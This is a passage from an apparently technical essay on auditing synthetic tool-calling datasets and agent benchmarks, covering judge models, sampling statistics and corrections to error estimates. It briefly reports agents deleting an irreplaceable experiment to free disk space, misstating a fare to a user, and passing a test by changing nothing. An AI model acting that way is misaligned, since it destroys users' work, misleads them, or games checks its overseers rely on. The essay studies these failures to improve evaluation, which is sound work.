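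Comparing records is the strongest check here for tasks that change something, but it depends on the expected records being right. If the generator writes both the calls and the expected records, and treats feet as metres, the same wrong distance will appear in both. The check also can't test a task that only looks something up, or catch an agent that finds a $239 fare and tells the user $29. It covers only the records included in the comparison, so the agent in Rahman and colleagues' example, which deleted an irreplaceable experiment to free disk space, would pass if the experiment's directory were left out.

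The comparison can also be too strict. After further training, Qwen3.8-27B left the hotel booking alone in all 20 attempts, but one still failed because a tag was missing. Whether a missing tag is a label error depends on the developer's rules.

### Judge models

A judge model reads the request as well as the calls, so it can in principle catch any of the ten kinds of error, but it also makes mistakes.

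In *ToolMind Technical Report*, Yang, Le and colleagues (2025) generated conversations in which language models played the user, the assistant and the tools. A judge then accepted or rejected each whole conversation. Because a good conversation can still contain a bad call, they also had each assistant turn judged separately and masked the turns that failed.

Yang and colleagues tested the second pass by training Qwen3-8B on their generated data with and without that pass. BFCL is the public tool-calling test from earlier sections, and τ-bench and τ²-bench simulate customer service.

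| Training data | τ-bench | τ²-bench | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 35.8 | 34.6 | 42.2 |
| Without turn-level filtering | 35.3 | 41.7 | 44.1 |
| With turn-level filtering | 42.3 | 38.9 | 46.9 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that turn-level filtering significantly improves performance, but training on the filtered data gave better results on only two of three tests and worse results on the third. The whole gain on τ-bench came from its airline tasks, where the score rose from 28% to 42%. There are only 50 of these tasks, so the gain amounts to seven more tasks passed. On the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the score fell from 48% to 42%. The 2.8-point improvement on BFCL is better evidence that the filter helps.

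*GenesisFunc* combines a judge with stricter rules. A program first checks the format and whether the assistant's statements match the tool results. GPT-4o then gives each dialogue a confidence score, and dialogues below 0.75 don't pass. *GenesisFunc* reports an error rate under 5% after this screening but doesn't say how many records that figure is based on. Over 80% of the remaining errors were in extracting argument values, and the rest included choosing the wrong function or misunderstanding the user.

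This pattern is to be expected. A wrong function often looks out of place, but the judge has to compare each value with the conversation to notice a date of the 21st instead of the 12th. Iskander and colleagues found a similar pattern in the data from 2023.

Skipping the whole screening process, including a human review of the doubtful dialogues, lowered the student's scores on the two parts of BFCL by only 0.6 and 0.7 points. Repeated runs varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points, so the drop may well be real. A large effect would have been surprising, since the human review covered only about 5% of the dialogues.

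Judge models only partly agree with people. The gpt-3.5-turbo judge in Iskander and colleagues' audit often raised false alarms, and Li, Ko and colleagues report a similar weakness in newer judges. ThinkingBox's simulated users sometimes state things they have no basis for, so two judge models debated whether each of 19,390 user turns was grounded. Two people who reviewed 120 of these turns mostly confirmed the "grounded" verdicts, but confirmed the "ungrounded" ones much less often.

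### Several models instead of one

A developer can require more than one model to approve a record, as APIGen allows and *ToolVision* does with its committee of eight. The developer can also have several models solve the same request and keep the record only if their calls match. Both methods catch one-off slips well, such as a mistyped phone number, because a second model is unlikely to make the same one.

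Checks that compare two models' calls are much weaker against a confusing schema. Kim and colleagues found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. The check cannot distinguish such a shared misreading from a correct reading. Requiring matching calls also removes correct records when a request has several good answers. For example, two models may check the phone's battery and take a screenshot in different orders, or word a message differently. Comparing the results of the calls avoids some of these false alarms.

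Disagreement between models is still useful when the request is ambiguous. If one model searches for buses on the 15th, another searches on the 16th, and a third asks the user for a date, the third is probably right, but a majority vote wouldn't select it. Such records are worth showing to a person before anyone discards them.

### Building the task from tool results

The last approach tries to prevent errors rather than catch them. OpenAI used a simple version in its drone notebook, writing each call before the matching request. *Firefly* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) extended the idea to chains of calls on real tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first explored the tools and recorded what they returned, then chose some of the results and wrote a task that leads to them.

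One task asks whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first, and how many years apart. The expected answer is amazon.com, registered in 1994, three years before netflix.com in 1997. The model had already looked up both domains, so this answer comes from real tool output. Running the tools first rules out invented results and calls that don't run, and it means the tools can always produce the recorded results. Lu and colleagues describe this as "guaranteeing label correctness by construction".

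The guarantee covers only what the tools returned. A language model still writes the request, picks out the answer and works out anything the tools didn't return directly, such as the three-year gap. It can make mistakes at each step. Lu and colleagues therefore had a judge model filter the tasks, and it rejected almost half. They then gave annotators 50 accepted and 50 rejected tasks in random order, without telling them which were which.

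| The annotators' verdict | Accepted by the judge | Rejected by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| The request is clear enough to write the call | 84% | 64% |
| Only one answer is defensible | 82% | 66% |
| The label is correct | 80% | 72% |
| All three | 78% | 38% |

In a sample of 50 accepted tasks, a fifth had a wrong label, so the true share could be anywhere from 11% to 33%. The label is the expected final answer. Tool output had to support every field, so an answer that merely repeated something from a tool's input counted as wrong. Not all of these labels would mislead a student model, but acceptance is far from guaranteeing that a label is correct.

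The judge was good at finding unclear tasks and poor at finding wrong labels. The difference between 80% and 72% could easily be chance. The judge may have missed wrong labels because its instructions covered things such as whether the answer was checkable, unique and readable, but did not include comparing the label with the tool output.

Building tasks backward also limits which tools can be used. Lu and colleagues used only servers that need no login and keep no memory between calls, which left 240 of the roughly 900 servers that offered any tools. This would exclude a tool like `BookBus`, where a mistake does the most harm.

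### The residual error rate

How much a check helps depends on the share of wrong records it rejects, *c*, and the share of right records it rejects by mistake, *f*. Suppose a share *e* of the records is wrong to begin with. Then a share *e*(1 − *c*) of all the records is wrong and passes, and a share (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) is right and passes. The residual error rate is the share of wrong records among those that pass:

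$$r = \frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c)+(1-e)(1-f)}$$

The table applies the formula to a file with 5% of its records wrong. When there are two judges, both must approve a record.

| Check | Wrong records rejected | Right records rejected | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 10% | 1.2% |
| One judge that shares the generator's misreading | 20% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Two judges with independent mistakes | 96% | 19% | 0.3% |
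| Two judges whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.25 | 92% | 17% | 0.5% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25. If both judges fully share the generator's misreading, the second catches no additional errors and the residual rate stays at 4.5%.

The first row also helps explain why people agree with a judge's rejections less often than with its approvals. Out of 1,000 records, 50 are wrong. The judge rejects 40 of those, along with 95 of the 950 correct records. So about 70% of the records it rejects are correct, even though the judge is fairly accurate.

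Lu and colleagues' audit of 100 tasks allows a rough estimate of these rates for a real judge. Scaled up to all 9,275 candidate tasks, of which the judge passed 5,144, the results imply that it rejected about 53% of the tasks with wrong labels and 42% of those with right ones. The share of wrong labels therefore fell only from about 24% to 20%. If tasks that are unclear or have several defensible answers also count as faulty, the judge did better, rejecting 69% of the faulty tasks and 28% of the good ones, which reduced the faulty share from 40% to 22%.

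The formula assumes that all errors are equally easy to catch, but a judge will usually find slips more easily than misreadings it shares. Suppose a file of 10,000 records contains 350 scattered slips and 150 copies of one misreading. If the judge catches 80% of the slips and 20% of the misreadings, 70 slips and 120 misreadings remain. If it also rejects 10% of the correct records, the error rate falls from 5% to 2.2%, but the misreading's share of the errors rises from 30% to 63%. The filter mostly removes scattered errors, which would have done the least harm because correct records can outweigh them when the student is trained.

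Filtering can even make a student worse. Suppose a tool has 600 records, of which 360 are right and 240 contain the misreading. A student trained on all of them that decodes greedily should learn the correct call. A judge with the same misreading will tend to mark the right records as mistakes. If it rejects 80% of the right records and 10% of the wrong ones, 72 right and 216 wrong records remain. The labels for that tool are then 75% wrong, and the student learns the misreading. The judge would have rejected 52% of the tool's records, which is unusually high, so a developer who tracks rejections for each tool would have a warning.

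### What filtering throws away

Checks also reject correct records, mostly from long and difficult tasks. If a check wrongly rejects 1% of correct calls and the developer discards any trajectory with a rejected call, about 5% of perfect 5-call trajectories and 44% of perfect 57-call trajectories are lost. The file loses hard tasks because the generator seldom solves them, and also because the judge can't follow some correct solutions.

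Rejecting every trajectory with a failed call also removes the examples of recovery. These examples are important to keep because, in ThinkingBox's runs, an average of about 80% of each model's failures involved the agent not recovering from a tool error, a failed precondition or an empty search.

Yang and colleagues avoid much of this loss by splitting each conversation into one training sample for every good assistant turn, with everything before that turn kept as context. The student still sees recoveries but trains only on the corrected calls, as with the masking that helped in *RS-Claw-Evolution*. The generator can also retry a rejected turn, as in Guo and colleagues' work with search trajectories, or a model can repair the record, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

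Human review can also recover correct records that automatic checks flagged. In *GenesisFunc*, experts reviewed the dialogues that failed the rules or had low confidence scores, which were about 5% of the total and took around 15 hours. They approved or corrected these dialogues and returned them to the file. This kind of review can't find wrong records that the judge accepted with confidence, because no person looks at those.

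## How large an audit must be

Few developers can read all 50,000 records in a file, but they can audit it by having people review a random sample. The sample has to be random because errors found by skimming, or among the records a judge flagged, reveal little about how common errors are in the rest.

A random sample can put an upper limit on the share of wrong labels, but it can't show that there are none, and it provides no information about requests missing from the file.

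### A sample with no errors

If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, *n* randomly chosen labels are all right with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *e* were large, a clean sample would be a surprise. The 95% upper limit *u* is the error rate at which only 5% of samples would be clean:

$$(1-u)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad u = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. They credit it to Hanley and advise using it only for samples larger than 30.

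| Records reviewed, all correct | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

Finding no errors in 100 records is therefore compatible with an error rate of nearly 3%. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge 12,726 synthetic product listings. All the judges agreed with each other and with the original label on 4,612 of them. An expert checked 100 of these and found no errors. The paper's estimate of 97.9% accuracy for the whole dataset treats all 4,612 labels as correct. If the error rate among them were at the upper limit of 2.95%, about 136 would be wrong, and the overall estimate would fall to 96.8%.

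### A sample with some errors

If the sample contains errors, the developer needs an interval. The exact method is Clopper and Pearson's, from 1934. For *k* errors in *n* records, the lower limit *l* and the upper limit *u* of a 95% interval solve

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}l^i(1-l)^{n-i}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i}=0.025$$

A sample with *k* or more errors would be unusual if the true error rate were at the lower limit, as would a sample with *k* or fewer if it were at the upper limit. (The clean-sample rule puts the whole 5% on one side because its lower limit is zero.) Three errors in 300 records give an estimate of 1% and an interval from 0.2% to 2.9%. The formula in many textbooks, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, would give −0.1% to 2.1%. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*,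 strongly discourage that formula because it performs poorly near zero, where developers hope the error rate will be.

They also recommend allowing for the size of the file when the sample is more than about a tenth of it. This reduces the sample needed for small groups of records. For a tool with 600 records, ruling out a 1% error rate takes 235 clean records instead of 299.

Often the developer only needs to decide whether to use the file, not estimate its error rate. For this, Klie and colleagues suggest acceptance sampling, which manufacturers use to inspect deliveries. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, then finds a sample size and a maximum number of errors such that files at the first rate usually pass and files at the second usually fail. Each plan in this table passes a file with 1% errors only 5% of the time, but the plans differ widely in how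 often they pass better files.

| Plan | Passes at 0.1% errors | At 0.2% | At 0.5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 records, no errors allowed | 74% | 55% | 22% | 5% |
| 473 records, at most 1 error | 92% | 76% | 32% | 5% |
| 913 records, at most 4 errors | over 99% | 96% | 52% | 5% |

The smallest plan rejects almost half of files with an error rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the limit. A developer who anticipates that rate should expect to need about 900 reviews rather than 300. Klie and colleagues found that reviewing records one at a time, with rules set in advance for stopping early, can take about half as many reviews as estimating the error rate with a confidence interval.

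Stopping without such rules invalidates the limits. A developer who keeps drawing new samples of 299 records from a file with 1% errors has about an even chance of getting a clean sample within 14 tries. Reviewing records until the results look good has much the same effect. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents intervals that stay valid whenever the reviewer stops. The method also sends people more of the records whose verdicts are hard to predict, and corrects for the uneven sampling. On a dataset of human preferences between chatbots, it needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative. Measuring an error rate near 1% requires a much narrower interval, so the saving may not carry over.

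### Counting calls from the same trajectory

All of these formulas assume that one error doesn't make another more likely. That assumption fails for calls in the same trajectory, where errors cluster. For marking names in text, for example, Klie and colleagues advise sampling whole sentences rather than individual names. The equivalent for agents is to sample whole trajectories rather than individual calls.

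A standard approximation shows how much the clustering costs. If *n* calls come from trajectories of *m* calls each, and errors within a trajectory have a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent calls. Ten trajectories of 57 calls contain 570 calls, but with a correlation of 0.1 they are worth only about 86. If all 570 are correct, the upper limit is about 3.4%, not 0.5%. To estimate the rate per call, it is better to check one random call from each of many trajectories, provided that they have similar lengths. The reviewer still has to read everything before that call, so this costs more time for each verdict.

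Scarinci and colleagues apply the same formula to their judges. The errors of the 21 configurations had an average correlation of 0.36, so their votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. A unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, which is a good reason to audit the unanimous cases too.

### Limits for each tool

A limit on the error rate for the whole file only weakly limits the rate for a single tool. If a tool has a share *w* of the records and the overall error rate is at most *u*, the tool's error rate could be as high as *u*/*w*. With *u* at 1% and 600 records out of 50,000, that is 83%, as in the earlier example where a student learned the wrong call. A random sample of 299 records would include only three or four for that tool.

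The remedy is a stratified audit, which draws a separate random sample for each tool. The table gives the number of clean records needed for 20 tools and the time needed to check them, assuming two minutes per record.

| What the audit establishes | Records per tool | Total | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% wrong in the whole file | not fixed | 299 | 10 |
| At most 10% wrong for each tool | 29 | 580 | 19 |
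| At most 1% wrong for each tool | 299 | 5,980 | 199 |
| At most 1% wrong for all 20 tools at once | 597 | 11,940 | 398 |
| At most 1% for four tools and 10% for the other sixteen | 299 or 29 | 1,660 | 55 |

The fourth row is stricter than the third because it accounts for the chance that any of the 20 limits is wrong. If every tool had an error rate of 1%, at least one would have a 64% chance of producing a clean sample of 299. Allowing each limit a 0.25% chance of failure instead of 5% keeps the total chance below 5%, but roughly doubles the sample needed for each tool.

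Few teams will spend 200 hours on this, and most don't need to. The audit in the second row takes about half a working week and rules out the worst case for a student, a tool with most of its labels wrong. It could still miss a kind of request that makes up a tenth of a tool's records and is wrong every time. A developer who suspects a particular kind of request, such as those with distances in feet, should sample it separately.

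The last row puts the effort where an error would do most harm. The four tools might book tickets, send messages, move money and delete files, while the other sixteen only look things up. If the aim is to estimate the total expected cost of errors, a rule that goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman gives the best split. The number of reviews for tool *s* should be proportional to

$$\pi_s\, h_s \sqrt{e_s(1-e_s)}$$

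where $\pi_s$ is the tool's share of real use, $h_s$ is the cost of a wrong call and $e_s$ is a rough guess at its error rate. If two tools have the same use and error rate, but a mistake with one costs 25 times as much, that one gets 25 times as many reviews. Each tool should also have a minimum number, because the guess at $e_s$ may be badly wrong.

To get an overall error rate from a stratified audit, the developer has to weight each tool's rate by its share of the file. Scarinci and colleagues audited 100 labels on which the judges were unanimous and 300 on which they were split but the majority agreed with the original label. They found 12 errors, all among the split labels. The raw rate was 3.0%, but the unanimous labels made up 40.8% of the two groups combined and only a quarter of the sample, so the weighted rate was 2.4%. Upper limits shouldn't be added up this way, because, as *Estimating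 Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, combining several 95% limits compounds their pessimism.

### Reviewers who miss errors

People overlook errors too. If a reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors, the chance that a sample looks clean is (1 − *ce*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the upper limit becomes

$$u = \frac{1-0.05^{1/n}}{c}$$

If a reviewer catches 70% of errors, an audit needs 427 records in which the reviewer finds no errors, rather than 299, to establish an upper limit of 1% on the error rate. A developer can estimate *c*, the share of errors the reviewer catches, by adding known errors to the sample, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

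Two reviewers who work separately can estimate the number of errors without planting any. Suppose there are *N* errors, and the reviewers independently catch shares *a* and *b* of them. The first finds *Na* errors, the second finds *Nb*, and *Nab* errors appear on both lists. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives *N*. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

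*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports suitable numbers for an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. Two people read the same 80 conversations without seeing the judge model's scores. One flagged defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. The estimated total is 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17. Together they flagged 16, so they missed about one. The overlap also suggests that the first reviewer caught about 89% of the defects (8 of the second's 9) and the second about 53% (8 of the first's 15). These estimates assume that every flag was a real defect, but Zhang and colleagues confirmed only seven of the eight flags on which the reviewers disagreed.

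The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Say there are 20 errors, and each reviewer catches 90% of ten easy ones and 20% of ten hard ones. On average, each finds 11, with 8.5 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 14. Together they find 13.5, so the estimate implies that they missed fewer than one error, when they missed 6.5. A schema that misled the generator may well mislead both reviewers, so at least one of them should know how the tool really behaves.

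Percent agreement is a poor substitute for this calculation. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers agreed on 72 of the 80 conversations, or 90%, but in 64 of those, neither reviewer saw a defect. When at least one saw a defect, they agreed only half the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61.

### Correcting a judge's count

A judge model can review the whole file cheaply, but the share of records it flags isn't the error rate. As in the formula for the residual error rate, let *c* be the share of wrong records it flags and *f* the share of right records it flags by mistake. The total share it flags is then

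$$p = c\,e + f\,(1-e), \quad\text{so}\quad e = \frac{p-f}{c-f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, introduced for estimating how common a disease is. Suppose a judge flags 6% of the file, finds 70% of the errors and clears 97% of the correct records. Then *f* is 3%, and the true error rate is

$$e = \frac{0.06-0.03}{0.70-0.03} \approx 4.5\%$$

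Nearly half of the flags are false alarms, but the judge also misses 30% of the errors, so the two mistakes partly cancel out.

The result depends heavily on *f*. If the judge clears 98% of correct records, the same 6% corresponds to an error rate of 5.9%. If it clears 96%, the error rate is 3.0%, and if it clears only 94%, false alarms account for all the flags. The developer has to measure both *c* and *f* on records that people have reviewed, and small samples can produce impossible estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the estimate of the judge's accuracy on missing items came from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

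A judge that flags almost nothing is also hard to correct. The automatic quality gate for Zhang and colleagues' ordering agent flagged none of 100 conversations in which human review confirmed 23 defects. When *p* is zero, the formula can only give zero or less. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to count overlapping comments in reviews of scientific papers, sets negative results to zero. It also resamples whole papers to compute its intervals, for the same reason that an audit of agents should treat each trajectory as one unit.

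The uncertainty in *c* and *f* carries over to the result. For a file of *n* judged records and a separate reviewed sample with $m_1$ wrong records and $m_0$ right ones, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance that in this notation is

$$\frac{1}{(c-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-e)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + e^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{m_1}\right]$$

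If the judge labels 50,000 records and humans review 300, of which about 13 are wrong, the 4.5% estimate has a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. The 300 human verdicts alone would give a smaller margin, 2.3 points. Lee and colleagues found the same on a dataset of chatbot comparisons, where none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to beat human review alone, although one was on an easier benchmark.

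The factor (*c* − *f*)² in the denominator explains why weak judges do so badly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the corresponding difference can change a lot with the model under review. When the same judge marked biology answers from two models, the difference was 0.38 for one and 0.09 for the other. A judge's accuracy measured on one generator's records may therefore not hold for another's.

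### Combining many judge verdicts with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, usually makes better use of the same data. It starts from the human verdicts and uses the judge to correct for an unlucky sample. If people find a share $\bar y$ of the sample wrong, and the judge flags shares $p_\text{sample}$ of the sample and $p_\text{file}$ of the rest of the file, the estimate is

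$$\hat e = \bar y + \lambda\,(p_\text{file} - p_\text{sample})$$

The original method sets λ to 1. Suppose people find errors in 5% of a sample, while the judge flags 7% of the sample but only 6% of the file. The sample probably has a higher rate of bad records than the file, so the estimate falls from 5% to 4%.

The method needs no assumptions about the judge's accuracy, but with a poor judge the adjustment can add more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) therefore uses the data to choose λ, the weight given to the judge, where a λ of 0 ignores the judge. In the example with a judge that finds 70% of errors and clears 97% of correct records, the best λ is about 0.5, which would change the 5% to 4.5%.

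Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variances for each method. Applied to the same 50,000 judged records and 300 human reviews, they lead to these margins:

| Method | 95% margin around 4.5% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±3.3 points |
| Human verdicts alone | ±2.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±2.3 points |
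| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±1.9 points |

With the best λ, the 300 human verdicts give an estimate as precise as about 450 would without a judge. With a judge that finds 90% of errors and clears 99.5% of correct records, the same 300 would be equivalent to about 1,400. So the method is worth using if the judge is good, but it still needs human review.

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the reviewed records have a different error rate from the file, as long as the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect records are the same in both, whereas prediction-powered inference in its usual form needs a random sample from the file itself. Neither method is much use when errors are very rare. At a true rate of 0.2%, more than half of all samples of 300 contain no errors, and the developer is better off using the exact upper limit on the error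 rate for a sample with no errors.

### Setting the tolerable rate in advance

A developer who decides what error rate to accept after seeing the audit will be tempted to accept whatever it shows. The limit should come from the cost of a wrong call and from how strongly the student reacts to wrong labels. Let *g* be the number of percentage points by which the student's error rate rises for each point of label errors, *M* the number of calls to a tool each month, *h* the cost of a wrong call and *B* the extra monthly cost that the developer is willing to bear. The highest tolerable error rate is

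$$e_\text{max} = \frac{B}{M\,h\,g}$$

Yuan and colleagues' experiment with planted errors suggests a *g* of roughly 0.25. The following example uses that value and a budget of $100 a month per tool.

| Tool | Calls per month | Cost of a wrong call | Tolerable error rate | Clean records needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable lookup | 100,000 | $0.02 | 20% | 14 |
| Ticket booking | 10,000 | $20 | 0.2% | 1,497 |

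The value of *g* is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from random damage to one dataset and one small student, so a developer whose tool can make expensive errors should measure it by training on versions of their own file. Systematic errors can raise *g* to 2 even for an ideal student that decodes greedily, if real requests have the same mix as the file. The tolerable error rate for ticket bookings would then be 0.025%, and showing that the labels meet it would require checking about 12,000 records and finding no errors. At that point, it makes more sense to have the assistant ask the user to confirm each booking.

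### What an audit report should state

Readers of an audit first need to know which records could have been chosen. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician's review of 60 records from a partly synthetic medical dataset, which led to the rejection of 16.7%. The paper says that the records came from an earlier version and that the pipeline was changed afterwards, so 16.7% should not be taken as the error rate of the published data. An audit report should therefore name the version of the file, the filters that had already run and any records left out. It should also say whether the unit was a call, a turn or a trajectory, how the developer drew the sample, how many records they planned to review and whether they stopped early.

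The report should include the reviewers' full instructions, including which values the generator was allowed to guess and how to handle doubtful cases. Scarinci and colleagues' expert was unsure about 6 of the 400 labels. The error rate is 3.0% if those labels are counted as correct and 4.5% if they are counted as wrong. The report should also list what the reviewers could see. They should not see the judge's verdict, because seeing it makes them more likely to agree with it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict.

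If there were two reviewers, the report should state how many records both rejected, only the first rejected, only the second rejected, and both accepted. Readers can then calculate the agreement, estimate the number of missed errors, and notice mistakes. Scarinci and colleagues report that their first expert overturned 12 labels, that a second expert disagreed with the first on only five records, and that the second expert's verdicts would overturn five labels. These numbers are inconsistent, because a second expert who disagreed on only five records must have agreed with the first on at least seven of the 12 overturned labels.

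Error rates and judge accuracy should both be reported with confidence intervals. The clinician's 16.7% error rate came from 10 of 60 records, and its exact confidence interval runs from 8% to 29%. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' judge models found 3 of 6 factual errors, which is compatible with a true detection rate from 12% to 88%.

Finally, the report should give the number of records, the number of errors and the upper limit for every tool and any other slice that matters, even where the sample is too small to be very useful. Scarinci and colleagues found error rates from 1% in French to 5% in Italian, with 100 records in each language, and note that they would need more than 1,000 per language to tell whether the difference is real. A table entry such as "0 errors in 12 records, upper limit 22%" for the ticket-booking tool would show the developer where to review next.

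## Tests of the finished model

The fifth premise is that any harm from the errors would show up in tests. The usual test uses records held back from the training file. A high score shows that the student agrees with the generator, so the test is only as reliable as the generator's answers.

### When the generator wrote the answers

Suppose a developer holds back 1,000 records, and 30 of their labels (3%) are wrong.

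| Student | Score on the test | Requests it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the generator exactly | 100% | 97% |
| Avoids all of the generator's errors | 97% | 100% |
| Copies the generator's errors and adds 20 of its own | 98% | 95% |

The last student beats the second on the test, although it is five points less accurate.

Only the wrong labels create a gap between score and accuracy. Let *C* be the number of wrong labels that the student copies, *F* the number of requests with a wrong label that it gets right anyway, and *n* the size of the test. Then

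$$\text{score} - \text{accuracy} = \frac{C-F}{n}$$

If 3% of the test labels are wrong, the overall score is off by at most 3 points, but the score for a single tool can be off by far more. The tool discussed earlier has 600 records, 500 of which repeat one mistake. If the test has the same mix, a student that repeats the mistake on every request scores 83% on that tool, while a student that always makes the correct call scores 17%.

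In the chess project *CHSM8* (2026), a small student model learned to reproduce the labels that a larger model, Gemma-4-31B, had given to games. The student's agreement with the teacher reached 106% of the teacher's agreement with itself, because greedy decoding removed the randomness in the teacher's answers. Yet 4.5% of the student's labels contradicted the reference data for the game, about the same as the teacher's 4.7%. In Hosen's study of an adviser model, the student's answers became more similar to the reference answers while their quality fell.

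The 47 points that Rezagholizadeh and Samiee's student gained on held-out records therefore measure increased agreement with their generator. Most of the gain is probably real improvement, since a small share of wrong labels can't account for so much, but it doesn't rule out harm from the errors. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) avoids the problem by labelling its test set independently of the teacher.

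Replacing the answer key with a judge model may not help if the judge is also the generator. *Preference Leakage* (2025) treats this as a form of contamination and measures how much more often a judge prefers student models trained on its own data. By contrast, *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) found no strong tendency for models to favour their own answers or to do better on questions they had written. But those questions came from documents, and a generator that misreads a schema has no such document to correct it.

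### Wrong answers in public benchmarks

A public benchmark has answers from someone other than the developer's generator, but some of those are wrong too. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *EigenData*, used a system of AI agents to audit 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL-V3, a version of the Berkeley tool-calling test. The system found faults in 143 of them (71.5%), and some had more than one kind:

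- 39 had a faulty schema. One schema required a whole number for a ticket's ID, but the database stored IDs as text, such as `ticket_001`.
- 91 relied on tools with bugs. Setting a car's headlights to `auto` turned them off.
- 82 had a wrong reference answer or scoring that was too strict. One answer contained a file's words in sorted order, though the tool sorts lines and the file had only one.

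A fault doesn't always change the result. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 200 of one model's runs on the newer BFCL v4, and the experts disagreed with the benchmark's scoring of 40 (20%).

Chen, Qi and colleagues repaired the tasks and changed the scoring. They describe the new scoring as judging the final state of the database, but their strictest score also requires certain key calls and a pass from a judge model. Separately, people judged about 40 runs per model on newly written tasks, without a reference answer.

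| Model | Original leaderboard | Repaired tasks, strictest score | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 63.1% | 42.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 61.4% | 38.0% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 32.5% | 65.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 68.0% | 32.5% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.9% | 22.5% | 23.3% |

Under human judgement, GLM-4.6 fell from first place to fourth and GPT-5.2 rose from last to third. Forty runs are too few to rank those two reliably, and they tie on the repaired tasks. But GPT-5.2's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 is much too large to be chance, even though the original leaderboard ranked DeepSeek-V3.2 higher.

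Similar corrections have changed the results of τ-bench, the customer-service test. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that faults in the tasks capped scores at about 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop. One reference answer gave a traveller a $150 certificate that company policy didn't allow. Many instructions were also too vague, such as a request to pay with "the credit card" from a customer who has two. GPT-5 came last of three models on the original airline tasks, with 45.3%, but first on the corrected ones, with 78.9%.

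Princeton HAL's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks. Sierra, the company that created the benchmark, included many of Cuadron and colleagues' corrections in a later release, *τ³-Bench*. But when Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) adapted a revised version of the benchmark into Japanese in *J-tau*, they still found about 10% of the airline and shop tasks invalid.

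Yano and colleagues also found a scoring flaw that matters when testing small student models. The benchmark left a run out of the average if the model kept returning nothing or a malformed call. Qwen3.5-4B returned nothing in half of its airline runs but scored 93.3%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 85.3%. When the researchers counted such runs as failures, its score fell to 28.7%.

Other tests have contained errors too. Terminal-Bench (2026), a test of command-line agents, corrected 28 of its 89 tasks. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reviewed 580 generated tasks by hand before release and corrected 101, even though its pipeline also replays the reference calls to check them. Comparing final records, as ThinkingBox does, can also miss failures. In one task that Vaghasiya and colleagues examined, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent passed the test by transferring the customer to a person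 and changing nothing.

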